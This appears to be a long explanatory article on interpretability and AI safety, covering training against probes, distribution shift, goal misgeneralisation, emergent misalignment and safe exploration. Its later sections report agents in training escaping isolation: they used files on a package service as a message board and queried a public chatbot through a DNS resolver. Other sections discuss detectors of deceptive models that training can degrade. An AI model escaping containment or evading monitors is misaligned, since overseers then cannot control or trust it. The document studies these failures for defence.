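Here π₀ and π\* are the probabilities that the model gives answer *y* before and after training, *c*ᵢ measures how strongly the answer shows quality *i*, and β limits how far training can move the model from its starting point. Each quality contributes its own term, so if people tended to prefer flattering answers, flattery gets one even though nobody meant to reward it.

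A developer who can measure flattery with a probe or a feature can subtract it from the reward:

*r*′ = *r* − λ*s*

where *r* is the original reward, *s* is the flattery score and λ is the strength of the correction. Steering the model towards flattery during training has a similar effect, because the steering then accounts for the flattery in the preferred answers. Bhalla and colleagues tested these methods by rewriting 5% of a model's training data to show traits such as cheerfulness or overconfidence. The model picked up the traits, and corrections during training greatly reduced most of them.

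They also used features to compare the preferred and rejected answers in Dolci, a widely used public dataset. Training on Dolci had made a model easier to jailbreak. A developer who finds such a problem in the data can correct it before training, which is a clear safety benefit. But the technique can shape any quality that someone can measure. Changing the sign of the correction strengthens a quality instead of weakening it, and the same paper uses this to improve a model's safeguards and to make it more playful or more formal.

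### Interpretability as a held-out test

Intentional design is Goodfire's name for McGrath's larger plan to choose what a model learns from each example. In a February 2026 essay for Goodfire, he imagines a second language model making that choice, guided by a written constitution. The experiment on hallucinations was the company's first demonstration of the plan.

The main objection is that interpretability should remain a held-out test, one that developers don't train on, so that its results stay informative. A commenter on Nanda's post argued that developers who train on a model's behaviour can still check its written reasoning, and if they train on the reasoning, they can still check the internals. If they train on the internals too and the bad signs disappear, they may have no way left to tell whether the model improved or the test got worse.

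Suppose 100 of every 1,000 models turn out deceptive, and a detector catches 80% of these but flags 5% of the honest ones. Now suppose developers train against the detector, so that it catches only 20% of deceptive models. The training might have made most models honest, or it might have changed very little.

| | Deceptive models per 1,000 | Models flagged | Share of unflagged models that are deceptive |
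|---|---|---|---|
| Detector used only as a test | 100 | 125 | 2.3% |
| Training against it works well | 20 | 53 | 1.7% |
| Training against it mostly fails | 80 | 62 | 6.8% |

If the training works well, a model that passes the detector is slightly safer than before, even though the detector is much worse. If the training mostly fails, a model that passes is about three times as likely to be deceptive as before. Developers would find it hard to tell the two cases apart, because the number of flagged models falls by about half in both.

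McGrath acknowledges this tension and proposes using separate interpretability tools for training and testing. Training tools have to use little compute because they run on every example. A test before release happens only once, so it can use slower, more thorough methods, such as AI agents that investigate a model at length. In the example, a second detector that had kept its accuracy would show which of the two outcomes had occurred.

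The proposal works only if damage to one tool doesn't spread to the others. McGrath concedes that many of today's best tools rest on the same assumption about how models represent concepts, which limits how independent they can be. He calls all the possible solutions hypothetical and says they would need extensive testing before anyone used them on a leading model. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) already applies a version of the split. It uses a probe to train models to write reasoning that matches their internal processing, then checks the gains with a separate behavioural measure.

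### Nanda's case for doing the research

Nanda argues that nobody knows whether training leading models on their internals would help or harm safety, and that researchers should find out. He does not claim that developers should train leading models this way. Some goals may be much easier to specify using a model's internals, such as good behavior that doesn't depend on the model knowing that someone is watching.

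He also thinks that critics apply a stricter standard to internals than to anything else. All training pushes a model to score well on an imperfect measure of good behaviour. Developers already train on a model's answers, even though answers are also the main thing they test. Nanda sees no reason in principle to accept this but forbid training on internals. The commenter who set out the sequence of checks replied that training on answers leaves other checks intact, whereas internals are the last check. Nanda answered that interpretability offers more than one check, since more complex tools may still work if simple probes fail.

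He also argues that internals do not yet provide a test worth protecting regardless of what developers must give up. In February 2026 he trusted no existing lie detector and regarded Anthropic's use of interpretability in its safety reports as experimental. He thought researchers had not shown any important use for internals apart from misuse probes. Anthropic's investigation of Mythos 5 seven months later partly supports him, because the company found its evidence from activations inconclusive. But critics can answer that the test may become important later, as written reasoning becomes less reliable, and that developers should avoid damaging it before then.

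Nanda suspects that how much training on a model's internals hinders auditing depends on the purpose of the training. He guesses that using internals purely to improve capability, such as writing tidier code, would probably do little harm to anyone's ability to audit the model for deception. Using them to make a model honest or harmless could do more harm, because auditors want to measure those qualities. Using them to prevent reward hacking, which he counts as both safety and capability, might also make deception harder to detect.

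He was most concerned about methods that regularly retrain the probe as the model changes. He expected them to work better, but also to make models harder to probe at all. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) has since tested this with probe scores in the loss, so the training signal did flow through the probe. Fixed probes gave poor results, so the researchers updated them throughout training. The honesty score of Alibaba's Qwen3-14B rose from 0.47 to as much as 0.75 on a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, and its general abilities stayed about the same.

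The researchers then trained new probes on the finished models. Given one honest and one dishonest example, a new probe rated the dishonest one more suspicious 98 to 99% of the time, compared with 99% for the original model. For harmful text, the figures were 85 to 90%, compared with 88 to 89%. This is evidence against Nanda's fear and against the strictest form of the held-out argument. But the largest model had 14 billion weights, and the researchers leave open what would happen under stronger training pressure.

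In both this experiment and Goodfire's, researchers could use other evidence to check whether the model had really improved, such as by looking up Babe Ruth's record or reading a harmful answer. They have no such check for a model that hides its intentions, and that is where critics most want to keep a held-out test.

The experiment also showed a limit of training with probes. The models trained against harmfulness almost never openly refused a harmful request. Many of their answers were garbled or irrelevant, and one model responded to a request for a bomb-making tutorial with a recipe for chicken fajitas. The probe penalised harmful content without indicating what a good answer would look like.

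### Whether commercial demand would spread the practice

Part of the dispute concerns who would use the technique. When Goodfire raised $150 million in February 2026, a LessWrong user asked in *themanxloiner's shortform* whether this was a big deal and how it compared with other interpretability funding. One commenter thought the investment would make the field's work harder overall, because the company's whole appeal was to measure misalignment and then train against the measurement. They expected the leading AI companies to be the natural buyers, since most of the money in AI is in training their models.

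McGrath replied in the thread that these companies would be terrible customers, because there are only a few of them, each would want exclusive rights, and each could rebuild the method itself once it knew the method worked. He said he would endorse using such techniques to train a leading model only after someone found a strong solution to the problem of keeping training and testing tools separate. The commenter welcomed this but pointed out that a large company could buy Goodfire.

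McGrath would not promise to refuse such customers altogether. He said that Goodfire might want to sell them monitoring tools, and that a good alignment technique is worthless if nobody uses it on the models that matter. He also mentioned techniques that help alignment and bring a small, limited gain in capability, such as reducing hallucinations. His conditions therefore allow the kind of dual-purpose result that companies are most likely to pay for.

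He also agreed with another participant that training on internals was only one of several directions for Goodfire and not crucial to its profits. Goodfire's announcement of the investment, *Our Series B*, gives such training more prominence, naming intentional design, including "interpretable training pipelines", as one of two main uses of its platform. The company now sells Silico, which Goodfire's *Build AI models the way you write software* advertises as the first platform for intentional model design.

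Nanda expected leading companies to be slow to adopt the technique, whoever sold it, because it would complicate training systems that are expensive to disrupt. A commenter disagreed and estimated that adding a probe's score to the rewards would take a few days of work. Nanda conceded that this version would be only fairly annoying to build. Someone in the discussion pointed out that developers have long used something similar. A reward model usually computes its score from the last layer's activations, much as a probe does, and this doesn't seem to have done anything terrible to interpretability.

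The critics' deeper worry is about the burden of proof. The commenter who defended the held-out test predicted that companies would adopt any technique that seemed to solve reward hacking, and would assume it did no damage until someone showed otherwise. Nanda replied that outside researchers could easily run that check, and that he would probably assign it to one of his own students. He added that, besides showing some damage, critics would have to show that the technique had failed at its purpose or that people needed the tool it damaged.

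## Distribution shift

Distribution shift is the difference between a model's training data and the inputs it receives in use. Developers can only test a model in situations they have thought of, and users will soon put it in others.

Let *P* be the distribution that the training examples come from, and *Q* the distribution of cases in deployment. Each example pairs an input *x* with its right answer *y*, and ℓ measures the error on one example. The average error of a model *f* on *P* is

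*R*(*f*, *P*) = E[ℓ(*f*(*x*), *y*)], with (*x*, *y*) from *P*

and *R*(*f*, *Q*) is the same average for examples from *Q*. Training makes *R*(*f*, *P*) small, and a test on fresh examples from *P* can confirm that it is small. But this does not guarantee that *R*(*f*, *Q*) is small too.

A company might train a classifier to tell cows from camels on photographs in which 95% of the animals stand on their usual ground, grass for cows and sand for camels. A model that uses only the ground would be right 95% of the time, while one that uses the animal's shape might be right 93% of the time, because some animals are half hidden. Training will favour the ground, since that gives the smaller error. If a desert rancher then buys the system and 90% of the rancher's cows stand on sand, the model will recognise only 10% of them, while a model that used shape would still recognise about 93%. The company's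 own tests would not have revealed this, because the test photographs came from the same distribution, *P*, as the training photographs.

Capability researchers study distribution shift because products fail outside the laboratory, while safety researchers worry that a system may behave well only in situations that someone has tested. Evaluation awareness, where a model recognizes that it is being tested, is an extreme case, as in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

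### How it became a safety problem

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) lists distribution shift as one of five research problems about accidents in machine learning. Its running example is a robot that cleans offices. If the robot learned its job on factory floors, it might use chemicals that are too harsh for an office, or try to wash an office pet with soap. Reward hacking, another of the five problems, results from choosing the wrong objective, but distribution shift can cause harm even when the objective is right, because the training data has gaps.

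According to the paper, a model should often perform well on the new distribution *Q*, and it should detect when it is performing badly so that it can act cautiously or ask a person. Any product team wants good performance, but detecting failure matters especially for safety. Amodei and colleagues had seen speech recognisers trained on clean recordings make confident mistakes on noisy ones. If a medical classifier does this, no doctor will check the diagnosis. Safety checks that rely on machine learning can fail silently in the same way.

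Most of the remedies in the paper came from existing work in statistics and machine learning. One, for cases where the inputs change but the right answer for each input stays the same, is to weight each training example by *Q*(*x*)/*P*(*x*). In the cow example, if the mix of animals doesn't change, a photograph of a cow on sand would count 18 times as much, because such photographs rise from 5% of the cow pictures to 90%. The method becomes unreliable when *P* and *Q* differ greatly, and nobody can test its assumption without labelled examples from *Q*.

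A year later, in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) turned distribution shift and seven other safety problems into small computer games. They called a problem a robustness problem if the agent's reward matched what the designers wanted, and a specification problem if it didn't. Two of the best learning agents of the time could not solve the games satisfactorily.

### Incompetent agents and agents with the wrong goal

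A robot in an unfamiliar building might bump into walls, or it might navigate skilfully to the wrong room. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call the bumping a failure of capability generalisation. Goal misgeneralisation is their term for the competent pursuit of a wrong goal. Formally, an agent shows it if its reward is low in the new environment and its paths τ on average satisfy

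*p*(τ | agent) > *p*(τ | device)

The left side is the probability of the path for a system that pursues some reward, averaged over many possible rewards. The right side is the probability for a system that isn't pursuing anything.

The best-known experiment by Langosco and colleagues uses CoinRun, a simple video game from capability research. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game to measure how well agents cope with levels they have never seen. A character starts on the left, dodges obstacles and collects a coin at the far right. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on these levels, then moved the coin to random places. The agents still dodged the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They had learned to move right, which had always led to the coin in training.

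A simple success rate can hide this failure. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels collected the coin in 59% of the levels where the coin was placed at random. But a baseline agent collected it in 55.5%, because a character that keeps moving right often runs into the coin by accident. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at staying alive.

Capability research tends to fix incompetence, but it may not fix a wrong goal. Langosco et al. give two conditions for goal misgeneralisation. Training must be varied enough to teach robust skills, and some easier goal must match the intended one during training but diverge from it later. Better training for skill can therefore turn an agent that fails harmlessly into one that competently does the wrong thing. A skilled agent with a wrong goal can also cause much worse outcomes than a clumsy one.

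In CoinRun, though, the fix was ordinary engineering. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agents' goals. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that varying the coin's position within the rightmost fifth of the training levels was enough to make an agent pursue coins anywhere. A capability team would welcome either change, because both raise the score.

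However, this repair requires someone to suspect which features the agent has confused. The 100,000 levels varied in layout and difficulty, but that variety didn't help because the coin was always in the same place. In a similar maze game, agents kept heading for the corner where the cheese used to be unless training had varied its position over quite a large region. Another agent learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of the trials that counted. The target in training was always both yellow and a line, so more examples of the same kind would not have shown whether colour or shape mattered.

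### Removing features that should not matter

Interpretability offers another approach when nobody has examples that separate the right rule from the wrong one. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) introduced SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming), in which a person looks at the features a classifier relies on and removes the irrelevant ones.

The test used short professional biographies. The classifier, built on a language model with 70 million weights, had to tell professors from nurses. In its training data every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so gender predicted the label perfectly. A balanced test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

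SHIFT begins by measuring how much each sparse-autoencoder feature affects the classifier's error *m*:

effect = *m*(feature set to zero) − *m*(unchanged)

An approximation lets researchers estimate this for many features at once. In the experiment, 67 features had enough influence to be included in the explanation. The researchers then read the passages that activated each feature most strongly, looked at the words it made more likely, and judged whether it was relevant to someone's profession. They judged 55 features irrelevant, including some that promote language associated with women, and set them to zero. As an optional last step, they retrained the classifier on the original data with those features still set to zero.

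The table shows accuracy on the balanced set. Gender accuracy is how often the classifier's answer matches the person's gender instead of their profession, so 50% means gender no longer influences the result. The worst group is the one of the four groups that the classifier labels least accurately.

| Classifier | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before SHIFT | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
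| After removing 55 features | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| After removal and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data instead | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

SHIFT did nearly as well as training on balanced data, without using any labelled examples of male nurses or female professors. Human judgement also picked features at least as well as the balanced labels did. When Marks and colleagues used those labels to pick the 55 features most responsible for detecting gender, profession accuracy was the same 88.5%, and accuracy on the worst group was lower. Individual neurons could not replace features, because people could interpret hardly any of them.

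The result serves both goals. A recruitment company would get a more accurate product, and male nurses would no longer lose out because of a pattern in old data. Marks and colleagues also have a safety concern beyond bias. They worry about training in which "the overseer approves" and "the behaviour is good" predict the reward equally well, as the coin and the end of the level did in CoinRun. If a person could find and remove the feature for approval, the model might have to rely on whether the behaviour is good.

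In the biography task, someone could read 67 features of a tiny model in an afternoon, and few people would dispute that gender is irrelevant to whether a person is a nurse. A large model could have thousands of influential features whose relevance is debatable. The autoencoders also missed between 1 and 15% of the variation in the activations, and a person cannot judge what they don't show. No one removed the bad features from Google DeepMind's feature-based probes, which performed disappointingly, so human judgement may have contributed more to SHIFT's success than the features did.

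SHIFT edits a finished classifier, while concept ablation fine-tuning applies a similar idea during training.

### The features behind emergent misalignment

Training a model on one narrow task sometimes changes its behaviour on unrelated tasks. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code. The trained model did so more than 80% of the time, according to a summary by Nature Asia. It also gave misaligned answers, such as that AI should enslave humanity, to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions, while the original model gave none. The team calls this emergent misalignment and first reported it in 2025.

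Later that year, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the cause inside the model (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). They reproduced the effect with bad advice on health, law, car maintenance and other subjects, then used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to compare GPT-4o's activations before and after training. They ranked the features by how much their activation had increased, steered the model with each of the top 1,000, and found the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly.

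The strongest feature responds to speech by morally questionable characters and to jailbreaks that ask the model to play a role. Wang and colleagues call it "toxic persona". Steering the original GPT-4o towards it produced answers in the style of a comic villain, and steering the misaligned models away from it suppressed their misbehaviour. Several of the other nine features relate to sarcasm.

In their explanation, the model learns during pre-training to imitate many kinds of character, including bad ones. When it is later trained on bad advice about cars, strengthening a villain's features is an easy way to make that advice more likely. A villain also gives bad advice on other subjects, so the model takes on the rest of the character too. This resembles goal misgeneralisation, since both "give bad advice about cars" and "be a villain" fit the training data.

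The feature also gave an early warning, becoming more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, while the team's behavioural test still showed no misalignment. Misaligned answers appeared only when the share of bad examples reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. The feature was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks, although that model scored zero on the main misalignment test.

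The repair, by contrast, required no knowledge of internals. About 120 examples of secure code almost completely removed the misalignment, and correct health advice worked nearly as well. Wang and colleagues also point out that their case was easy because they already knew about the misbehaviour, could produce it at will, and were studying a model after brief training. When they ranked features without using the questions that reveal misalignment, the toxic persona and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100. That is promising for finding unknown problems, but they don't know how well they could have identified the harmful features without knowing what to look for.

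Later work supports the persona account in other models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open-weight models. Steering with single features made aligned models misbehave in up to 62% of answers and brought misaligned ones almost back to normal. The team searched a million web documents for the source of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports only a partial repair. Training a Llama model on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 41%, and steering it towards honesty reduced this to between 21 and 24%.

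Other researchers doubt that the effect is general. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models. In most cases, stopping training earlier avoided it while keeping over 90% of the performance on the intended task, because models learned the task before they became misaligned. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found only limited evidence of stable internal signs and suggests that the misbehaviour may partly reflect quirks of the data and the tests. The training method also matters. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports that a model with 32 billion weights became broadly misaligned when researchers trained a small set of added weights on insecure code, but not when they trained all of its weights on the same data.

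An engineer who correctly identifies the feature behind an unwanted trait can still make the model worse when trying to fix it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites an experiment in which steering a model away from the persona during training raised misalignment from about 24% to 51%. This fits the logic of preventative steering, which steers towards the unwanted trait during training. The experiment used one small model and one run per condition, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

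### Predicting behaviour in new situations

Ideally, a developer would know how a model will behave under *Q* before releasing it. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of the features of Claude 3 Sonnet, expresses the hope that interpretability could be a "test set for safety" that shows whether a model that seems safe in training will be safe in use. This would work only if findings about a model's internals on familiar data also hold on unfamiliar data.

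*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) examines this question in 270 small transformers that judged whether strings of parentheses were valid. In training, a model could get every answer right either by counting, since only the valid strings had as many opening as closing parentheses, or by checking that the parentheses nested properly. The two rules disagree only on strings such as ")(", which the models never saw in training. All the models scored at least 99% on familiar strings, but some had learned to count and others to check nesting.

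Some attention heads distinguished the places where closing parentheses had outnumbered opening ones. Models whose heads did this on familiar data usually followed the nesting rule on new data, so Li and colleagues could often predict the rule without showing a model any new strings. They then switched off the attention patterns to test whether these caused the behaviour. Doing this for the most common type of head made models follow the nesting rule more often, which means the pattern interfered with the rule despite being a reliable sign of it. Switching off attention patterns reduced accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average but had large effects on new ones. A researcher who ran the causal test only on *P* could therefore have dismissed a component that mattered much more on *Q*.

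Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) took a different view of causes in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. They tried to predict whether each answer from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was correct. In one task, the model had to say whether an item's price lay between two limits. Researchers already knew which part of the activations represents the result of that comparison. Huang and colleagues copied that part from a new problem into problems the model had already solved, and checked whether the answers changed as they should. If they did, the model had probably done the comparison in the new problem correctly.

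Each method was scored by how well it ranked correct answers above wrong ones, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. When the currency sign changed from dollars to lira, an ordinary probe on the last word of the prompt fell from 0.96 to 0.63, while the causal method fell only from 0.91 to 0.86. The causal method was the best in eight of ten tests with changed inputs.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Huang's team predicted individual answers from one model, so it helped to check the parts that produce the answer. Li's team compared many models, so a harmless by-product of a rule could serve as a sign of that rule. Neither approach transfers easily to a leading model. Nobody will train 270 copies of a leading model to repeat Li's comparison, and Huang's method requires a known mechanism. Researchers have identified one for comparing two prices but not for deciding whether to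 deceive someone.

Predicting how training changes a model's character is even harder. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) trained three language models towards 24 traits, one at a time, and measured how training each trait affected the others. Training a model to be cooperative made it more willing to help with harmful requests, and training it to claim sentience increased its drive for self-preservation. They compared several ways to predict these side effects, none of which used the models' internals. The best was to run the same training on other models, which gave predictions that had a correlation of 0.71 with the actual effects. Forecasts from Claude Opus 5.5 reached only about 0.35. A method that predicted these effects from activations before training would be valuable to both safety and product teams, and these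 correlations are baselines for judging it.

The tools themselves can also fail under shift. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) found that on unfamiliar data, the share of variation that a probe could explain fell from 64% to 40% for one quantity and from 64% to 34% for another. This drop is hard to interpret, because the model may represent the quantity less well or the new data may contain less information about it. In a controlled experiment with a small network, *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (2026) found that a sparse autoencoder's explanations became steadily less faithful as the inputs moved away from its training data. Adapting the tool to the new inputs restored almost all of the lost faithfulness. By contrast, Claude 3 Sonnet's features were found using text alone but also responded to the right concepts in images. *Scaling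 Monosemanticity* describes this result as cause for optimism but very preliminary.

*Position* (2026), a paper on the science of AI, proposes making such shifts a standard test of explanations. Researchers who have found a real mechanism should be able to predict what the model does after they change the data in a way that preserves the mechanism but breaks the shortcuts. For example, someone who claims that the cow classifier recognises shape should predict that it will recognise cows on sand, and a few dozen photographs would prove them wrong.

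Some researchers want to use the same knowledge to build better models. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) proposes finding the internal components that still work on unfamiliar data and rewarding a model during training for relying on them. The stated aim is better performance, but a model that stopped using shortcuts would also have fewer hidden failures. Its goals would not necessarily be better, because an agent could still use its most robust components to run past the coin.

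## Safe exploration and value alignment

The agent that ran past the coin had learned by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a score. At each step the agent observes its situation, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. Its rule for choosing actions is its policy, π. Training makes actions more likely if they lead to a high total reward, so it moves towards the policy that maximises

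*J*(π) = E[Σ *r*ₜ]

Here *r*ₜ is the reward at step *t*, the sum covers one attempt at the task, and E is the average over many attempts. For a language model, the policy is the model, and an action is a piece of text, such as a computer command. The reward often comes only at the end of the attempt, for instance when a program passes its tests.

An agent that learns by trial and error has to try actions before it knows what they do, and some may cause harm. Safe exploration means learning without causing that harm. Value alignment would still be a problem if every trial were harmless, because the agent pursues whatever earns reward, and the reward may poorly reflect what people want.

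### A limit on harm

Researchers usually state the problem of safe exploration by giving each step a cost *c*ₜ as well as a reward. The agent then has to

maximise E[Σ *r*ₜ] subject to E[Σ *c*ₜ] ≤ *d*

where *d* is the most harm the designers will accept in an average attempt.

Suppose a warehouse robot can take a shortcut through an aisle where people walk, or go the long way round. The manager will accept one near-collision per shift on average.

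| Policy | Parcels per shift | Near-collisions per shift | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the shortcut | 100 | 4.0 | No |
| Always go the long way | 70 | 0.2 | Yes |
| Take the shortcut on 21% of shifts | 76.3 | 1.0 | Yes |

The mixed policy is the best one allowed. A designer might try to get the same result by subtracting a fixed penalty of *k* parcels for each near-collision. The shortcut would then score 100 − 4*k* and the long way 70 − 0.2*k*, so the robot would always take the shortcut if *k* were below about 7.9 and never take it if *k* were higher. Many algorithms therefore adjust the penalty during training. They maximise

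E[Σ *r*ₜ] − λ(E[Σ *c*ₜ] − *d*)

and raise λ when the cost is above the limit or lower it when the cost is below. In this example λ would hover around 7.9.

The limit applies only to an average, so a robot could meet it with 100 near-collisions in one shift and none in the next 99. It also applies only to the finished policy, so it doesn't cover near-collisions during training. A robot that has ten in each of its first 500 training shifts causes 5,000 in total.

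Safety Gym, which OpenAI released in 2019 with the paper *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, was an early attempt to measure progress on this problem. Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, was one of its authors. Simulated robots have to reach a goal, press a button or push a box without entering dangerous areas or hitting fragile objects. The layout changes from one attempt to the next, so a robot can't memorise a safe route. The benchmark records safety violations separately from reward, and it also counts them over the whole of training to measure how much harm a robot did while learning.

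Ordinary algorithms earned the most reward in Safety Gym but committed many safety violations. Versions with an adjustable penalty kept violations close to the allowed limit but earned less reward. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presents a successor to Safety Gym as a unified benchmark for the field. Ji later co-wrote the survey *AI Alignment*.

Robotics teams want safe exploration for practical reasons. A robot arm that hits the table may break, and a team with only one arm then can't collect data until someone repairs it. A web company that lets an algorithm experiment with prices has a similar interest, since a bad experiment can lose customers. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) cites work from both AI safety and robotics, including *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and studies on tuning robots automatically and moving them safely from simulation to the real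 world.

Safe exploration also makes systems more capable. Engineers often train robots in simulation because real mistakes are expensive, but a simulator never matches the world exactly. A robot that could practise safely in a real kitchen would learn things that no simulator had included. Better methods for safe exploration would therefore probably help both safety and capability research, though researchers in the two fields may disagree about which outcomes to count as harmful. A product team will count broken robot arms and lost customers, but it has less reason to count harm to people who are not customers and are unlikely to sue.

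### Language-model agents that explore

In Safety Gym, the simulator reports every collision, but nobody can list every harm a language model could cause by running commands, sending messages and opening websites.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model whose ability to persist at hard problems for a long time gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. During limited use by staff, it failed in ways that pre-deployment tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access.

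The agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 had also found routes that OpenAI had not foreseen. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, the agents wrote files to an internal service that supplied software packages. Agents that were supposed to be isolated used these files as a message board and reached the internet through the same service. OpenAI suspended some training for two weeks and tightened its controls.

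OpenAI paused training for a second time in September. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reports that on 20 September an agent working on a search task discovered that it could use a DNS resolver, a service that translates website names into network addresses. The agent used it to send questions to a public chatbot, although it was not supposed to have internet access. The pause covered the training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models and lasted until 1 October.

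The monitoring system detected the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. But according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026), the run continued for about two and a half hours after detection. While training was paused, OpenAI had its own agents try to escape from the isolated environments and contact each other. The agents found vulnerabilities the company had not known about.

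OpenAI then changed how its agents explore. All reinforcement learning for its frontier models now uses a stored copy of web pages, so agents practise searching without touching live websites. Each agent works in a restricted environment inside a separate virtual machine, and a further barrier cuts the whole computer cluster off from the internet. The company's strongest models keep testing these barriers.

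A central system called Control Room can also stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. That would have made little difference in September if most of the delay came before anyone gave the order. OpenAI now stops a job automatically when monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the pause, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

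These measures make the agent's surroundings safer but don't make the agent more careful. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the company's approach to each stage of a model's life. According to a summary by 日本時事新聞, OpenAI does not yet think it can rely on alignment alone to prevent harm during research, because models at that stage have not finished their safety training and researchers may use them in much larger groups than customers do. OpenAI gives the example of 10,000 agents that worked on the Navier–Stokes problem, a mathematical problem about fluid flow. Once staff start to use a model for real work, where it can reach the internet and the company's source code, OpenAI relies more on alignment and monitoring.

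The pause illustrates why capability researchers need safe exploration. One agent's unauthorised questions to a chatbot stopped work on OpenAI's most capable models for 11 days. The stored web should let training continue with less risk, but it also introduces a distribution shift, because an agent that has practised only on saved pages will later encounter live ones that change, require passwords and respond to its actions.

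### What interpretability could add to safe exploration

Interpretability has contributed very little here. The algorithms tested in Safety Gym adjust a penalty according to measured costs, without analyzing what the policy has learned. Most of OpenAI's new containment measures are network engineering.

The main exception is the use of activation probes in monitoring. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had focused its monitoring on staff use of frontier models and on frontier reinforcement learning, and had not covered every training job that used tools. The company expanded the monitoring after the breach. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. Monitoring caught the September agent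 faster than that, but the probes are only the first layer of OpenAI's system, so the catch is weak evidence that the probes themselves are effective.

Interpretability might also supply part of the missing cost. If a probe could estimate the probability that an agent's next action would take it outside its permitted environment, a program could block actions for which the estimate was too high. In the September case, a log might show only odd requests to look up website names, while the activations might show that the agent was composing a question for a chatbot. Nobody has shown that a probe can do this reliably for new kinds of escape, and the activation evidence from Anthropic's investigation of Mythos 5 was weak even after the event.

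If the filter blocks an action while the agent is still training, the agent gets no reward for that action. The filter would in effect train the agent against the probe, which could make the probe less reliable. Developers could avoid this by stopping the attempt and leaving it out of the training data, but they would lose the chance to teach the agent that the action was wrong.

### How human feedback became a product technique

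Containment can prevent an agent from doing harm while it learns, but the agent also needs a worthwhile goal. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, published in 2017 by Paul Christiano, Jan Leike, Dario Amodei and colleagues from OpenAI and DeepMind, describes a way to teach goals that are hard to write as a formula. People watched pairs of short clips of an agent and chose the better clip in each pair. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 of these choices.

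The method, now known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), uses a reward model to turn people's choices into a score. For language models, the reward model is usually itself a language model whose last step produces one number instead of a prediction of the next word. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, give the standard measure of error. For a question *x*, a preferred answer *y*₁ and a rejected answer *y*₂, it is

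loss = −log σ(*r*(*x*, *y*₁) − *r*(*x*, *y*₂))

where *r* is the reward model's score and σ turns the difference between two scores into a probability. If the preferred answer scores 2 and the other scores 1, the reward model gives a 73% probability that a person would prefer the first, and the loss is 0.31. With the scores reversed, the loss is 1.31, so training would push them apart in the right direction. Once it has learned from enough comparisons, the reward model can score millions of new answers without a person reading them, and reinforcement learning trains the language model to score well.

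OpenAI's InstructGPT made the commercial value of this clear. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Long Ouyang and colleagues started from GPT-3, which had learned only to continue text. It might respond to a question with more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web. They trained it first on answers written by people and then with RLHF. Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. Later that year, OpenAI used a similar method for ChatGPT. Zhang and colleagues call RLHF the dominant way to align language models.

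One reading of this history is that alignment and capability are inseparable. People call an assistant capable when it does what they ask. A model that has the right information but responds with more questions is neither aligned with its users nor much use to them. If capability means what people can get done with a model, better alignment increases capability by definition.

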